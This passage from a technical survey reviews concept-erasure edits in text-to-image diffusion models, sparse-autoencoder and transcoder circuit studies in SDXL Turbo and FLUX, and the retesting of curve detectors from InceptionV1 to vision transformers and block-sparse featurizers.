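These edits have the advantage of not overriding explicit requests. After Orgad and colleagues edited professions to produce more men, captions of the form "a female [profession]" still produced women 99.7% of the time. After they edited "physician" towards balance, "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. Inserting a random gender into each caption would sometimes wrongly add "male" to that one.

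Tests on general captions can miss damage to related concepts. Basu and colleagues tested DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit on 320 captions of everyday objects. The average CLIP-Score was 30.04 before editing. After style edits, it was 29.61 with DiffQuickFix and 29.99 with LocoEdit. After object edits, it was 29.32 and 29.40, respectively. These small drops suggest that the edits did little harm to the model overall, but an average over everyday objects would barely change if removing one painter's style also damaged the styles of three similar painters.

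### Erasing many concepts at once

The formula sums over all edits, so it can in principle make any number of them at once, but in practice the side effects add up. When Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits together, TIME still changed 75% of the pictures from related captions, but the score on neighbouring captions fell to 47%.

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on a list of 1,000 artists. They erased some of the artists by mapping each of their names to the output for "art", and preserved the rest. The table shows the effect on ordinary captions, which mention none of the artists. LPIPS measures how different a picture looks from the one the unedited model generates for the same caption and random seed. FID measures how far the pictures as a group are from real photographs.

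| Artists erased | FID | CLIP-Score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 31.3 | – |
| 10 | 15.6 | 31.5 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 15.1 | 31.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 30.1 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 72.4 | 21.1 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.5 | 16.8 | 0.47 |

When up to 100 artists are erased from the model, its pictures still match their captions and look about as realistic as before, but the same seed no longer produces the same picture. Erasing 500 badly damages the model. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good pictures.

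The formula may also explain the collapse. Artists' names share parts of their embeddings with ordinary words, so mapping hundreds of names to one output shifts much of the embedding space towards "art", including captions about buses and kitchens. The preserved set also shrinks as the erased set grows, which makes it harder to tell which change caused the collapse. In a separate test that erased only ten artists, the researchers had to preserve at least 500 others to keep interference with the remaining artists close to zero. But 500 artists were still on the preserved list when the model collapsed, so a short list can't be the whole reason.

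*ACE* (2025) confirms this limit, noting that UCE becomes less effective at around 100 simultaneous erasures. *SPEED* (2025) keeps the closed-form approach and maps each erased concept to a more general one, such as Snoopy to "dog". It still has to balance an erasure error against a preservation error.

Methods that edit the text encoder have better reported results for large numbers of edits, though on easier tests. ReFACT performed almost as well with 90 sequential edits as with single edits. DiffQuickFix removed 50 artistic styles, and its CLIP-Scores for ten styles or objects at once were close to those for one at a time. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports editing up to 300 concepts with little effect on held-out concepts, while the comparison methods declined rapidly.

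### Closed-form edits against fine-tuning

The main alternative is to fine-tune the model until it stops generating a concept. Gandikota and colleagues compared UCE with ESD-u, a variant of Erased Stable Diffusion that trains everything except the cross-attention layers. They erased ten ImageNet objects, one at a time, and used an image classifier to check whether the object still appeared in the generated images.

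| | Unedited model | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased object recognised | 78.2% | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| Other nine objects recognised | 78.2% | 79.8% | 63.2% |

UCE did better on both counts without a preserved set. ESD-u sometimes removed only part of an object, such as a church's crosses and tinted windows, and left the building. UCE's erasure was also incomplete, since the classifier still found a garbage truck in 14.8% of the pictures meant to have none. The ten objects, which include a golf ball, a parachute and a French horn, have little in common, so this is a weak test for side effects. Checking whether erasing "garbage truck" spoils other trucks would be more informative.

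Fine-tuning with ESD-u cut the number of pictures flagged for nudity by 64%, compared with 49% for UCE. But ESD-u also changed ordinary pictures about twice as much, with an LPIPS of 0.23 against 0.12. A model's owner might reasonably accept these changes to remove harmful content, but probably not to remove one painter's style.

The comparison is less even when many artists are erased at once. Gandikota and colleagues limited the fine-tuning methods to 1,000 training steps in total, regardless of the number of artists, because longer training damaged the models. Each added artist therefore left fewer steps for the others, which helps explain why some of these methods erased less as the number of artists grew.

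Orgad and colleagues also compared TIME with fine-tuning the text encoder, which took ten minutes and struck a much worse balance between changing images for related captions and preserving those for neighbouring ones. They used a learning rate of 0.01, which is very high for a pretrained transformer, so a more careful attempt might have come closer to TIME's results.

Basu and colleagues report that DiffQuickFix is about 1,000 times faster than two fine-tuning methods, with similar CLIP-Scores. This speed matters more to a company that gets a new removal request every day than to one that edits a model once before release.

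Researchers have since combined the two approaches. *ACE* describes MACE as the state of the art in 2025. MACE first uses a closed-form edit to reduce image positions' attention to the unwanted concept, then makes small learned adjustments. This seems sensible because the formula makes most of the change with little computation, and training handles what it misses.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, and the edits are less reliable on later models. LocoEdit worked on SD-XL, but it removed less of an artist's style from SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 than from version 1.5. DiffQuickFix failed on some factual edits in version 2.1.

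LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd has no easy fix. The T5 encoder spreads information about a subject over several tokens. Basu and colleagues doubt that editing all of them would help, because this could destroy too much other information.

Closed-form editing is harder to apply to some diffusion transformers, such as FLUX. The method edits the key and value matrices mainly because their inputs usually depend only on the caption. FLUX updates its text representation from block to block, so those inputs also vary with the picture and the denoising step. A formula can still change the matrices, but it would have to set their outputs for these varying inputs.

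Even a successful edit mainly changes which images the model generates when a prompt names a concept. It leaves most of the image-generating network unchanged, so an erased concept may well remain in the weights.

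## Sparse features and circuits inside diffusion models

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as they did with CLIP, to study how the denoising network represents concepts such as a rose. A closed-form edit can make a generator draw blue roses, but it doesn't explain that representation. Training an SAE on a generator is harder than training one on CLIP because a layer's activations change from one denoising step to the next, but testing its features is easier. Each position in the activations corresponds to a region of the picture, so a researcher can switch a feature on in one region and see what appears there.

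### Steering Kandinsky through its image embedding

*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, June 2024) describes an early experiment that steered an image generator by editing its input embedding, leaving the denoising network unchanged. The generator was Kandinsky 2.2, an open model that can draw a picture from a CLIP image embedding. Daujotas trained an SAE on the CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. The SAE explained 88% of the variance and had 163,840 features, of which only about 58,000 were ever active. Daujotas changed some of an image's features, added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and had Kandinsky draw the result. When the reconstruction error was not added back, the pictures lost some quality.

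To preview a feature, Daujotas set it to 7.5 times its highest activation in the dataset and redrew a standard template picture. A human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen previews clearly showed the intended change. Features that barely altered the template tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts. Google's Gemini model then labelled each feature using its top images and its preview, and the rater called 63% of a sample of labels good or great. Because Gemini had seen the previews, they can't be used to test its labels independently.

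Daujotas's follow-up, *Case Study: Interpreting, Manipulating, and Controlling CLIP*, used more varied pictures from the web. About 60 features were active per image, and the SAE explained only 65% of the variance. Several features often seemed to represent the same thing, which made steering harder. Because the embedding describes the whole picture, an edit can add a robin but can't control where it appears. The approach also doesn't show how the denoising network draws the robin.

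### Drawing with features in SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs inside the denoising network of SDXL Turbo, a version of SD-XL that needs only one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that read the caption through cross-attention. The researchers chose the four with the most effect on the picture and trained one SAE on what each block adds to the residual stream:

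$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{\mathrm{out}}_{ij} - D^{\mathrm{in}}_{ij} \approx \sum_{\rho} S^{\rho}_{ij}\, f_\rho .$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the position on a 16×16 grid, $f_\rho$ is the vector of feature $\rho$, and $S^\rho$ is the map of where that feature is active. Generating pictures for 1.5 million captions produced 384 million training vectors per block. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each position.

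To draw with a feature, one marks a region with a mask $M$ (1 inside, 0 outside), picks a strength $\alpha$ and replaces the block's output with

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \alpha M_{ij} f_\rho .$$

The researchers' demo page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, lets users try over 20,000 features. The interpretability company Goodfire built a similar drawing tool in *Painting with concepts*, using the block down.2.1.

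Surkov and colleagues proposed a role for each block after experimenting by hand, then compared the roles with the results of an editing benchmark.

| Block | Proposed role | Edits for which the benchmark selected its features most |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Overall composition | None |
| mid.0 | Abstract, low-level meaning | None |
| up.0.0 | Details | Adding, deleting or changing objects; content; pose |
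| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | Colour, material, background, style |

The benchmark runs the model twice with the same noise and nearly identical captions, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same caption with "bunny" instead of "pig". A segmentation model outlines the animal in each image. The researchers rank features by how much their activation differs between the two outlined regions, then subtract one animal's features during generation and add the other's. A good edit moves the picture towards the other caption, as measured by CLIP, without changing much else.

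On 296 examples, SAE features worked better than neurons for eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which sometimes reappeared elsewhere in the picture. A simple baseline that transfers the whole difference in activations, without an SAE, was also highly effective. As more features are transferred, the SAE edit approaches the baseline's result, so the SAE's main advantage is that a researcher can transfer only part of the difference.

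The benchmark gives limited evidence about the blocks' roles because it counts how often a block's features differ between the two runs, not how much those features affect the picture. The count is low for down.2.1, even though painting with that block's features has strong effects. The count may be low because the two runs share their noise and most of their caption, which makes their compositions similar.

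### One dictionary or many

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on single-step generations, but the SAEs still explained much of the variance at every step of four-step SDXL Turbo and ordinary 20-step SDXL. Most features active at one step were also active at the next.

Surkov and colleagues made one adjustment for ordinary SD-XL, which predicts noise both with and without the caption. Adding a feature for both predictions partly cancels its effect, so they add it when computing the prediction with the caption and subtract it when computing the one without.

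Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Revelio*, trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each denoising step. Each SAE is fitted to the activations at its own step, but it is hard to follow a feature across steps because the SAEs may not learn matching features. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used SAEs to follow concepts through Stable Diffusion's steps and found that the first steps set the composition and the middle steps set the style. TIDE, a method for diffusion transformers, gives the SAE the step number as an input.

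### Removing concepts with features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained each SAE on all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 together, but chose features separately for each step. They used one SAE for objects and another for styles, each on a different block of the U-Net. To remove a concept $c$:

1. Generate pictures with and without the concept, and record the average activation $\mu$ of every feature at every step $t$.
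2. Score each feature $i$ by how much larger its share of the total activation is when the concept is present:
$$\mathrm{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu_i(t,c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t,\text{not } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,\text{not } c)} .$$
3. Select the features with the highest scores, on average about two per object.
4. During generation, wherever a selected feature is more active than its average, replace its activation $f_i$ with $\gamma\,\mu_i(t,c)\,f_i$, where $\gamma$ is negative. Leave the other features alone and add back the reconstruction error.

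Because $\gamma$ is negative, the method doesn't just switch the concept off. It pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects. They used classifiers to check whether the unwanted concept was gone and whether the model could still generate the other styles and objects. The table compares the method with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the closed-form method UCE, and SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights most relevant to the concept.

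| | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron did best overall at removing styles, but SalUn was better at removing objects on every measure. After SAeUron removed an object, nearly a quarter of the test pictures no longer had a recognisable style, so its object features probably also encode some style.

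The SAEs also had an advantage on this benchmark because their training captions combined the same 20 objects and 50 styles that it tests, though in different wording. Removal worked for some concepts missing from the SAE's training data, but it was less accurate. This matters because a company rarely knows in advance which concepts it will have to remove.

SAeUron slows generation by about 10%. It resisted prompts optimised to bring back a removed concept much better than the other methods did. However, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can protect a hosted service but not a model with public weights, which anyone can run without the SAE.

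Later methods try to separate concepts more cleanly during training. *SAEmnesia* (2025) trains the SAE with supervision, and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds an objective that gives different concepts different patterns of active features. *Concept Acupuncturist*, another paper on the approach, appeared in October 2026.

### DifFRACT: transcoders for two streams

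In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used transcoders to trace circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that generates a picture in four steps. Its first 19 blocks are "double-stream" blocks, which process image tokens and text tokens with separate weights. The two streams exchange information only through a shared attention layer. The next 38 blocks process both streams together.

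Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, with 49,152 features each. The step number $t$ sets a learned scale and shift for the MLP's input $x$:

$$x' = x \odot (1+\mathrm{scale}(t)) + \mathrm{shift}(t), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x' + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

They retrained the transcoders of two blocks without the step number to see whether it helped. Removing it made almost no difference in the image stream, but in the text stream, the transcoder for block 12 needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. One might expect the opposite, since the image changes from step to step and the caption doesn't. The image result fits Surkov and colleagues' finding that a dictionary trained on one step works on others.

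They also trained SAEs on MLP outputs in three blocks, with the same architecture and step conditioning as the transcoders. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' error was similar or slightly lower in both streams of all three blocks, even though their task was harder. But errors add up when all 32 transcoders replace their MLPs at once. The pictures kept their layout and general style but differed in fine detail, and the final compressed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals.

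Mazur and colleagues build a graph as follows:

1. Pick a target feature at one position and one denoising step.
2. Compute the edges into the target with one backward pass, treating attention weights as fixed, as in a language model.
3. Repeat this for the most influential sources, up to 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU.
4. Add up each feature's edges over all positions, keep a map of where it was active, and remove the weakest nodes and edges.

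For targets in the image stream, a typical finished graph has about 310 nodes. On average, its features account for only 46% of the part of the target's input that depends on earlier features and the prompt, and error nodes account for another 30%. Graphs for text targets are more complete, with features accounting for 84%. When the researchers removed single features from the original model, the rank correlation between the measured effects and the graph's predictions was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets.

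### Testing the circuits

To test a graph, Mazur and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by a number $\alpha$ while the model generates a picture. In most of the experiments, annotators judged the results without knowing which intervention had produced them. However, the researchers chose the circuits through exploration. They looked through about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested something to test.

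**Exchange between the streams.** In graphs for 20 image features, text sources supplied 90% of the attribution at the first step and 5% at the last. If the graphs are right, changing text features should affect the image only in the early steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of 36 pictures. The cat remained in every picture when the same features were suppressed during the last two steps. Graphs for FLUX.1[dev], a related model that takes 50 steps, showed the same shift. The shift was weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where image sources supplied 64% of the attribution near the end.

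**Placement.** For the caption "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of an image feature for red contained text features for "left". When the researchers swapped the objects in the caption, the graph contained features for "right" instead. Amplifying "right" and inverting "left" at a strength of 10 moved the red object to the right half of the picture in 85% of cases, compared with 39% for inverting "left" alone at the same strength. The researchers found no clearly interpretable position features in the image stream, so these graphs don't show how the model turns the word into a location.

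The graph for a watercolour feature contained nothing about the painting's subject. Its five stylistic sources included features for steam and clouds, bright mixed colours, haze and pastel shades. Steering all five together made a picture of a cat look more or less like a watercolour, but the annotators didn't evaluate this test.

**Composition of meaning.** The graph for "baseball bat" included features active on the words for the bat itself and on related words such as "glove" and "batter". Suppressing the related features left a plain stick in 87.5% of pictures, compared with 27.1% when the researchers suppressed the features for the bat itself. A vision-language model put the 87.5% figure at 37.5%, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats. Its ratings also showed a larger effect from suppressing the related features, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

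The most careful comparison concerned colour. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX tends to draw a red one. The graph suggests that this happens because features active on "stop sign" push the image feature for red up more than the features for "white" push it down. The researchers suppressed the red feature together with three text features, and varied only how they chose the text features. The table shows one annotator's judgements of 240 pictures per row.

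| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the caption | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three that differ most from a neutral caption | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active together with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

On FLUX.1[schnell], features chosen with the graph did better on colour than features that are often active together with red, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who only wants the right colour may therefore gain little from building a graph for this model. The graph-chosen features did destroy fewer objects, though this difference was also smaller when measured with the vision-language model. They had a clearer advantage on the other two models, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5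 Medium they still destroyed the object in a third of the pictures where the model had originally drawn it red.

FLUX often draws a cat when prompted for "a room without a cat", even though text features for emptiness are active. Amplifying those features produced pictures without a cat 12.5% of the time, barely more than the 8.75% without intervention. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat every time. The prompt's negation evidently reaches the text stream but has little effect on the picture.

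### What a picture proves about a feature

Features that are active on the same things can have different effects when steered. Mazur and colleagues found two image features in neighbouring layers that were both active on reflections. Suppressing the later one often deformed the water as well, while suppressing the earlier one usually left the surface intact. This difference was visible only in the generated pictures, because the two features' activation maps looked much the same.

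Steering is weaker evidence about what a feature does in an ordinary run, because steering strengths are often far outside the feature's normal range. Daujotas's previews used 7.5 times the highest activation in the dataset. Negative strengths are always outside the normal range, since a ReLU feature can't go below zero. If a feature has an activation of 2, setting $\alpha=0$ removes its contribution, but setting $\alpha=-30$ adds 60 times its vector in the opposite direction.

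*DifFRACT* found a text feature in the graph for a cat feature that was active on the word "dog" and seemed to suppress cats. Inverting this text feature while suppressing the dog features turned dogs into cats in 36% of pictures. Suppressing the dog features alone, at a higher strength, did so in 3%. But inverting a vector that pushes cat features down will push them up, so the cats may have appeared because the intervention added them, not because the model had been suppressing them. Setting the text feature to zero would test that more directly.

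A realistic image doesn't prove that the activations were normal either. The model has learned to produce plausible images, so its later layers may turn an abnormal activation into the closest plausible image. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed red in "a red apple", most of the apples came out green, which reflects the apples in the training data more than the red feature. Images can also contradict a feature's obvious label. When asked for five objects, the model drew 5.3 on average, and amplifying the features for "five" raised this to 6.4. Features for larger numbers did produce more objects, so the number features seem to represent something closer to "more" than to an exact count.

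Controls can rule out some of these explanations. In the reflection experiment, applying the same multiplier to two features ranked low in the graph changed none of the 85 pictures. However, multiplying a weak activation changes it less than multiplying a strong one, so random directions of equal length would be a fairer control. Testing a range of strengths also helps. For the "left" and "right" features, a strength of 3 almost never changed the composition, 10 usually moved the object, and 30 ruined 59 of 80 pictures. Mazur and colleagues tested a range of strengths only for that pair.

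## Curve detectors retested, from InceptionV1 to vision transformers

Curve detectors are probably the most closely studied features in any image model. Researchers first found them as single neurons in InceptionV1. Later studies looked for them using SAEs in the same network, SAEs in a vision transformer, and block-sparse featurizers, a newer kind of dictionary whose units have several dimensions. All four studies measured responses to drawn curves at known angles, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

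### Ten neurons and a hand-built copy

Mixed3b, a middle layer of InceptionV1, has ten neurons that respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. In 2020, the Circuits researchers tested them by drawing curves at every orientation and many radii. Some drawings activated a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The colour of the curve made little difference.

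The researchers displayed the responses in radial tuning plots, where the angle around the centre is the curve's orientation and the distance from the centre is the neuron's activation. A neuron that prefers one orientation therefore appears as a petal. Orientation covers the full 360° because an arch rotated by 180° becomes a bowl. The ten petals covered most of the circle but left two large gaps near the top and smaller ones near the bottom.

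One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 image crops by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated one of the neurons. The crops that activated it strongly were mostly curves. But strong activations are rare, and when activations were weighted by size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves together made up only 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors, including curves too subtle for a person to notice, and to noisy images that wrongly activated the neuron. Barely visible changes to a drawing could also shift the neurons' activations by several standard deviations.

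The strongest evidence came from the weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons from line and edge detectors. They then used this explanation to set the weights of an artificial network by hand. The artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations. This test is demanding because a copy built from an explanation missing an essential step would probably fail. However, it covers only drawn curves, so it gives little evidence of how the copy would handle photographs.

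### SAE features in the gaps

The gaps in the radial plot could mean that InceptionV1 can't represent some orientations, or that it represents them with combinations of neurons. To find out which, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. A slight difference in one normalisation step made the PyTorch version of the model behave quite differently from the original, so Gorton corrected it first.

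Layers such as mixed3b consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the curve neurons are concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters. Gorton trained an SAE on this branch alone, with eight times as many features as the branch has neurons. Most positions in an image produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled large ones more often for training.

Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to several of the orientations that no neuron covered. InceptionV1 had therefore represented those orientations, but researchers had missed them by looking at one neuron at a time.

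The SAE also split up neurons with mixed roles. One neuron responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the SAE separated it into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. The SAE split a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different orientations, into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened.

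That trend supports Gorton's suspicion. It also means that whether InceptionV1 appears to have a double curve feature depends on a training setting that nobody can infer from the network.

Restricting the SAE to one branch also mattered. Gorton later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b's branches together and found that even the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had about a fifth of their positive weight elsewhere. The curve features were among the most concentrated, so the restriction probably affected them less than other features. Gorton describes the study as a set of early examples and doesn't try to show systematically that SAE features are better than neurons.

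### Curves inside a patch

These results all come from one convolutional network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports curve detectors in a very different architecture, a supervised ViT-B/16. The researchers found them in the second layer while labelling SAE features by hand, then made radial tuning plots for them. Each feature preferred one angle, and together the features covered the full circle.

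To make the plots, the researchers drew a curve inside each patch of an image, varying its angle and curvature. They took a feature's highest activation over all patches, then its highest activation over all images with the same angle. The plots show that the feature prefers an angle, but not how consistent the preference is. A feature that responded only to tightly bent curves would have the same plot as one that responded to curves of every radius. The InceptionV1 experiments reported orientation and radius separately.

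The drawings also never crossed from one patch into the next, so the experiment doesn't test whether the ViT's curve features are more tied to position than InceptionV1's curve neurons. They may be, because the same ViT has a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that responds only when the corner lies within a single patch. A convolutional network applies the same filter across the picture at closely spaced positions, so a curve can't be split between patches in this way.

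The SAE's training images could affect the angles too. Some orientations are more common than others in ordinary photographs, and an SAE may learn more features for the common ones. *IRIS* (2026), a study of orientation selectivity in vision transformers, rotates each training image by a random angle to remove this bias before training its SAEs.

The ViT study also traced how one curve feature forms, by applying its circuit method to the feature's activation instead of the class score. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 fed a line feature in layer 1, which fed a curve feature in layer 2. In layer 3, curves and lines combined into a feature for the upper half of a round shape. The researchers found similar circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP, and note that InceptionV1 also builds lines from contrast and curves from lines.

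The resemblance is encouraging, but the evidence is much weaker than for InceptionV1's circuit. As in the study's other graphs, the graph's edges are gradient estimates averaged over all patches, so four short lines along an arc and the same four lines scattered over the picture could produce similar edges. Nobody has read the ViT's curve algorithm from its weights or built a copy of it by hand. Doing so might be easier for curves that fit inside one patch, because a single token then contains the whole curve and the early MLPs could in principle detect it without attention.

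### From single directions to blocks

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) questioned whether separate curve features exist. A curve's orientation varies continuously and returns to its starting point after 360°, so a network might represent it as a loop in activation space. An SAE, whose features are single directions, would have to divide that loop among several features.

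Suppose, for example, that a network represents orientation $\theta$ by the two numbers $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, which trace a circle. An SAE that can use only one feature at a time must approximate each point with the nearest feature. With $n$ evenly spaced features, an orientation is at most $180°/n$ from the nearest one. At that distance, the feature captures a fraction $\cos^2(180°/n)$ of the vector's squared length.

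| Features in the dictionary | Share captured at the worst orientation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 85% |
| 16 | 96% |

An SAE that can use two features at once can capture every orientation exactly with four features, one for each direction along the two axes. The network is the same in each case, so the number of "curve detectors" depends on the dictionary's size and how many features the SAE can use at once.

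A block-sparse featurizer groups directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks. In the version that Fel and colleagues use most, a block $g$ consists of $b$ perpendicular unit vectors, the rows of $D_g$. For an activation $x$, written as a row vector,

$$z_g = \gamma\, x D_g^{\top}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned scale and $S$ contains the $k$ blocks with the largest $\lVert z_g\rVert$. Training minimises the reconstruction error. There is no ReLU, because it would restrict each block to part of its space. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly a concept is present, and its direction indicates which variant of the concept it is. In the circle example, one block with $b=2$ is equally active at every orientation, and the direction of $z_g$ is the orientation itself.

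Fel and colleagues derive this design from a statistical model of activations. Each block is off with probability $1-\pi$. Otherwise its code can lie anywhere in a ball $\mathcal{B}_R$ of radius $R$, with equal probability throughout. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a fixed dictionary, the most probable code minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x - zD\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\Bigl(\tfrac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{B}_R)\Bigr),$$

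where $\lVert z\rVert_{2,0}$ is the number of active blocks. The penalty charges for switching a block on, but the position inside the block is free. Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation, and keeping the $k$ largest blocks is one approximation.

Fel and colleagues tested whether the method can recover known structure by building 128-dimensional artificial activations from 128 factors. Half the factors were single directions, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of four factors. The researchers matched each factor to the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the factor's contribution that block reconstructed. Three versions of the method scored an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE and 0.99 for a reconstruction using the correct subspaces.

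The gap is partly due to the scoring. For each factor, the test counted only as many SAE features as the factor had dimensions, so an SAE that covered a circle with eight features got credit for two. That's fair if the goal is to find the circle as one object, but the gap doesn't mean that the SAE lost half the information. The artificial data also follow exactly the model that the method assumes, so the test can't show that real networks fit that model.

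### The curve block and its Fourier modes

Fel and colleagues used InceptionV1's curves as a real test case in which the answer was partly known. They trained a block-sparse featurizer with $b=16$ and found a single block that was active for drawn curves at every orientation. As the orientation changed, the block's output traced one closed loop. Individual neurons and Gorton's SAE features each responded to only a narrow range of orientations.

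InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors if you count neurons, more if you count SAE features, and one if you count blocks. All three descriptions include sensitivity to a curve's orientation, but their agreement is not fully independent because they are all based on activations from the same network. The ViT result is the only one of the four from a separately trained model with a different design, so it is the best evidence that the finding extends beyond InceptionV1.

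To see how the block encodes orientation, Fel and colleagues split its output $m(\theta)$ into Fourier modes:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega\ge 1}\bigl(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta + b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\bigr),$$

where $m_0$, $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are vectors. Mode 1 repeats every 360° and distinguishes an arch from a bowl. Mode 2 repeats every 180°, so it treats them as the same, and mode 3 repeats every 120°. The first three modes carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

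Any response to an angle, even random noise, can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so the researchers needed a baseline. They kept the first mode of the input to the block, replaced everything else with noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same block. The table gives the percentage of variance in each mode. The last row gives values calculated for neurons whose response to a curve $\delta$ degrees from their preferred orientation is $\cos 2\delta$ up to 45° and zero beyond.

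| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's raw response | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Baseline: mode 1 plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Calculated for narrowly tuned neurons | 45 | 31 | 16 | 6 |

The second and third modes are hundreds of times stronger in the real block than in the baseline, which rules out noise. This doesn't show that the network uses a special Fourier code, because neurons that each respond to a limited range of orientations produce much the same modes (last row). The 2020 experiments had already found neurons of roughly this kind. A set of such neurons would be a better baseline.

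The two descriptions are compatible. A neuron that weights the first three modes equally responds as $\cos\delta + \cos 2\delta + \cos 3\delta$, which falls to zero at 45°. With the first mode alone, its response would reach zero only at 90°. Higher modes therefore let a neuron respond to a narrower range of orientations on the loop. Fel and colleagues also suggest that curve neurons whose response repeats at 180° take input from the second mode. This would explain why some curve neurons in InceptionV1's earlier layers respond weakly to the opposite orientation, but the paper doesn't trace the connections.

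The single block is also a little less surprising because its 16 dimensions can hold all ten curve neurons without compression. The more interesting result is that training put the curve directions together in one block, although nothing in the objective was specific to curves. The analysis was purely statistical, however. Fel and colleagues didn't remove the block from InceptionV1 to see what the network would lose.

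### Blocks in DINOv3 and SDXL

Curves might be unusual, so Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions a typical concept needs. They trained 288 featurizers on the final-layer patch tokens of a DINOv3 ViT-B, varying the block size $b$, the dictionary size and the number of active blocks. They then calculated each block's stable rank, the measure of independent directions that the archetypal SAE work applied to whole dictionaries. For a block, it ranges from 1 to $b$. The average levelled off between two and four, even when blocks had 16 dimensions.

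Stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. If each mode's variance is split evenly between its two directions, InceptionV1's curve block would also have a stable rank between two and four, even though its first three modes take up six dimensions. The DINOv3 figure is therefore better read as the number of dominant directions per concept than as the total number of directions.

A second comparison counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label stands for several directions. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while naming 24 active features out of 12,288 takes about 247. In the version with perpendicular directions, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. In a version with fewer constraints, the best size ranged from one to three, and a block of size one is an SAE feature. Fel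 and colleagues consider the general advantage of blocks more reliable than any exact best size.

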